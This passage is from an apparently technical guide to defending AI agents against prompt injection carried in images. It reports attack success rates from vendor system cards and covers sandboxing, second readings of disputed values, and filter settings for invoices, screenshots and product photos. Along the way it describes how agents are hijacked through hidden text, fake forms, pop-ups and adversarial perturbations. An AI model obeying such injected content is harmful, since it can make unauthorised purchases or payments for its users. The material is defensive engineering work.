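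Real attempts fall between these extremes. VentureBeat (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. When the model worked through a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 99% after 24 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. In some scenarios, almost every attempt evidently failed. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

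Other tests by Anthropic found lower attack success rates. Anthropic's article about its browser agent reports that added safeguards reduced attack success on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts. According to The Decoder (2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, though with that many scenarios the true rate could still be about 2%. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

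TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attackers wrote to it directly and higher ones when the attack came through tools or outside content. OpenAI says it trains GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions and uses monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

These public accounts contain little about image preprocessing. The prompt injection part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has headings for outside testers, a bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use, but none for image preprocessing. Both companies' developer guides discuss image size, mainly in terms of accuracy, cost and technical limits. The companies may use undisclosed filters. Their low prompt-injection rates are also weak evidence of resistance to perturbations like WebMirage, which give the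 model no instruction to refuse.

Both companies' published advice puts more weight on limiting damage. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and warns that this potential damage grows as agents become more capable. Anthropic had come to routinely give Claude access that could take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier. *Is Claude Safe?* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Anthropic advises running Claude in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. A virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but an agent with a payment card can still make a bad purchase.

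Tenten, a software agency, recommends read-only access by default, short-lived passwords and human approval before irreversible actions. It also cites OpenAI figures showing that a safeguard's value can change with the model. On an internal test of unintended computer use, a safeguard called Auto-Review reduced failures from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a cut of 80%, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a cut of 25%.

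### Keeping the original for a second reading

Cleaning can change a digit or make it unreadable, so keeping the original image is sensible. The agent's software can compare readings from several cleaned copies and return to the original if the readings differ on an amount or account number.

When cleaned copies of an image disagree, the system shouldn't automatically trust the original, because an attacker could then cause a disagreement to get the unfiltered image to the agent. A safer design gives the original to a separate reader that has no tools and returns only the disputed value. The software should normalise the file before the reader sees it and enlarge only the relevant area. It can then check the value against other information, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. If the conflict remains, a person should decide, as Qian and Kang recommend for conflicts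 between images and text.

Comparing a model's answers to altered copies of an image is a poor general way to detect attacks. JailGuard, which flags an image when those answers differ, caught only 8% of the attacks in the tests reported by *SnapGuard* and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. One likely reason it missed so many attacks is that readable instructions usually survive in every copy, so the answers don't differ.

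Comparing individual values should work better than comparing whole answers, but it still requires some second readings. If clean copies disagree on 2% of values and an invoice has five important values, about 10% of invoices will need a second reading. The developer should also count the errors that remain after that reading.

### Choosing settings for three kinds of image

A single filter for every image would be either too strong for invoices or too weak for product photos. The table gives example limits for each, which a developer would need to adjust.

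| | Scanned invoices | Live screenshots | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum clean cost | 0.5 points on exact values | 2 points on completed tasks | 4.5 points on product choices |
| First settings to try | Normalise the file, resize once at most, no blur | Full size, no filter on text or buttons | Purification, noise or heavy JPEG on the photo only |
| Main attacks to test | Hidden text, false account details | Fake forms, pop-ups | Hardened perturbations |
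| Most important later layer | Supplier records and payment limits | Limited permissions | Price check and confirmation |

The first step is to set the maximum clean cost. If attackers tamper with a share *q* of inputs, the break-even limit is

maximum clean cost = hijacks prevented per 100 attacks × harm of a hijack × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Suppose attackers tamper with one product page in 200, a filter prevents 45 hijacks per 100 attacks, and a hijack is as bad as 20 failed tasks. The filter then does more good than harm if it lowers the agent's success rate on untampered pages by less than 45 × 20 / 199, or about 4.5 percentage points. A developer who doesn't know how common attacks are can calculate this limit for several attack rates.

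The next step is to measure how many errors preprocessing adds on the developer's own clean images. If 600 clean invoices produce no new errors, the true rate of new errors is probably below 0.5%. One new error would raise that limit to about 0.8%. For screenshots, suppose a task takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. To keep the task completion rate from falling by more than 2 percentage points, preprocessing can lower the success rate of each step by only about 0.12 points.

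A small loss in completed tasks due to filtering is hard to detect. Measuring the change in completion rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 1,900 tasks if the filter changes the outcome of one task in five. Filtering only the images that come from strangers avoids most of the problem.

For product photos, the developer can compare the filters that fit within the limit. In AgenticPure, the 4.5-point limit would exclude JPEG at quality 10 but allow noise of 24 and the four-step purifier, which protected the agent much better. The noise only just meets the limit, so the developer would need to test it on more clean pages to confirm this.

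The developer then has to attack the chosen setting with full knowledge of it and recalculate the limit. If the filter now prevents only 30 hijacks per 100 attacks, the limit falls from 4.5 to 3.0 points, equal to the purifier's measured loss on clean inputs. For invoices and screenshots, adaptive testing should include larger text and ordinary-looking requests. It should also include runs with the image filters switched off, to see whether the action check and permissions can contain an attack that gets through.

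A filter that passes these tests may not suit the next model, so the developer should rerun the clean images and compute new perturbations after each change of model, image library or size limit. Old perturbations are a poor test of a new model because they often fail on a different architecture even without a filter. Between updates, the developer can track how often copies of the same image give different results, detectors raise alarms and users reject proposed actions. A sudden change may indicate an attack, or it may have a harmless cause, such as a shop redesigning its pages.
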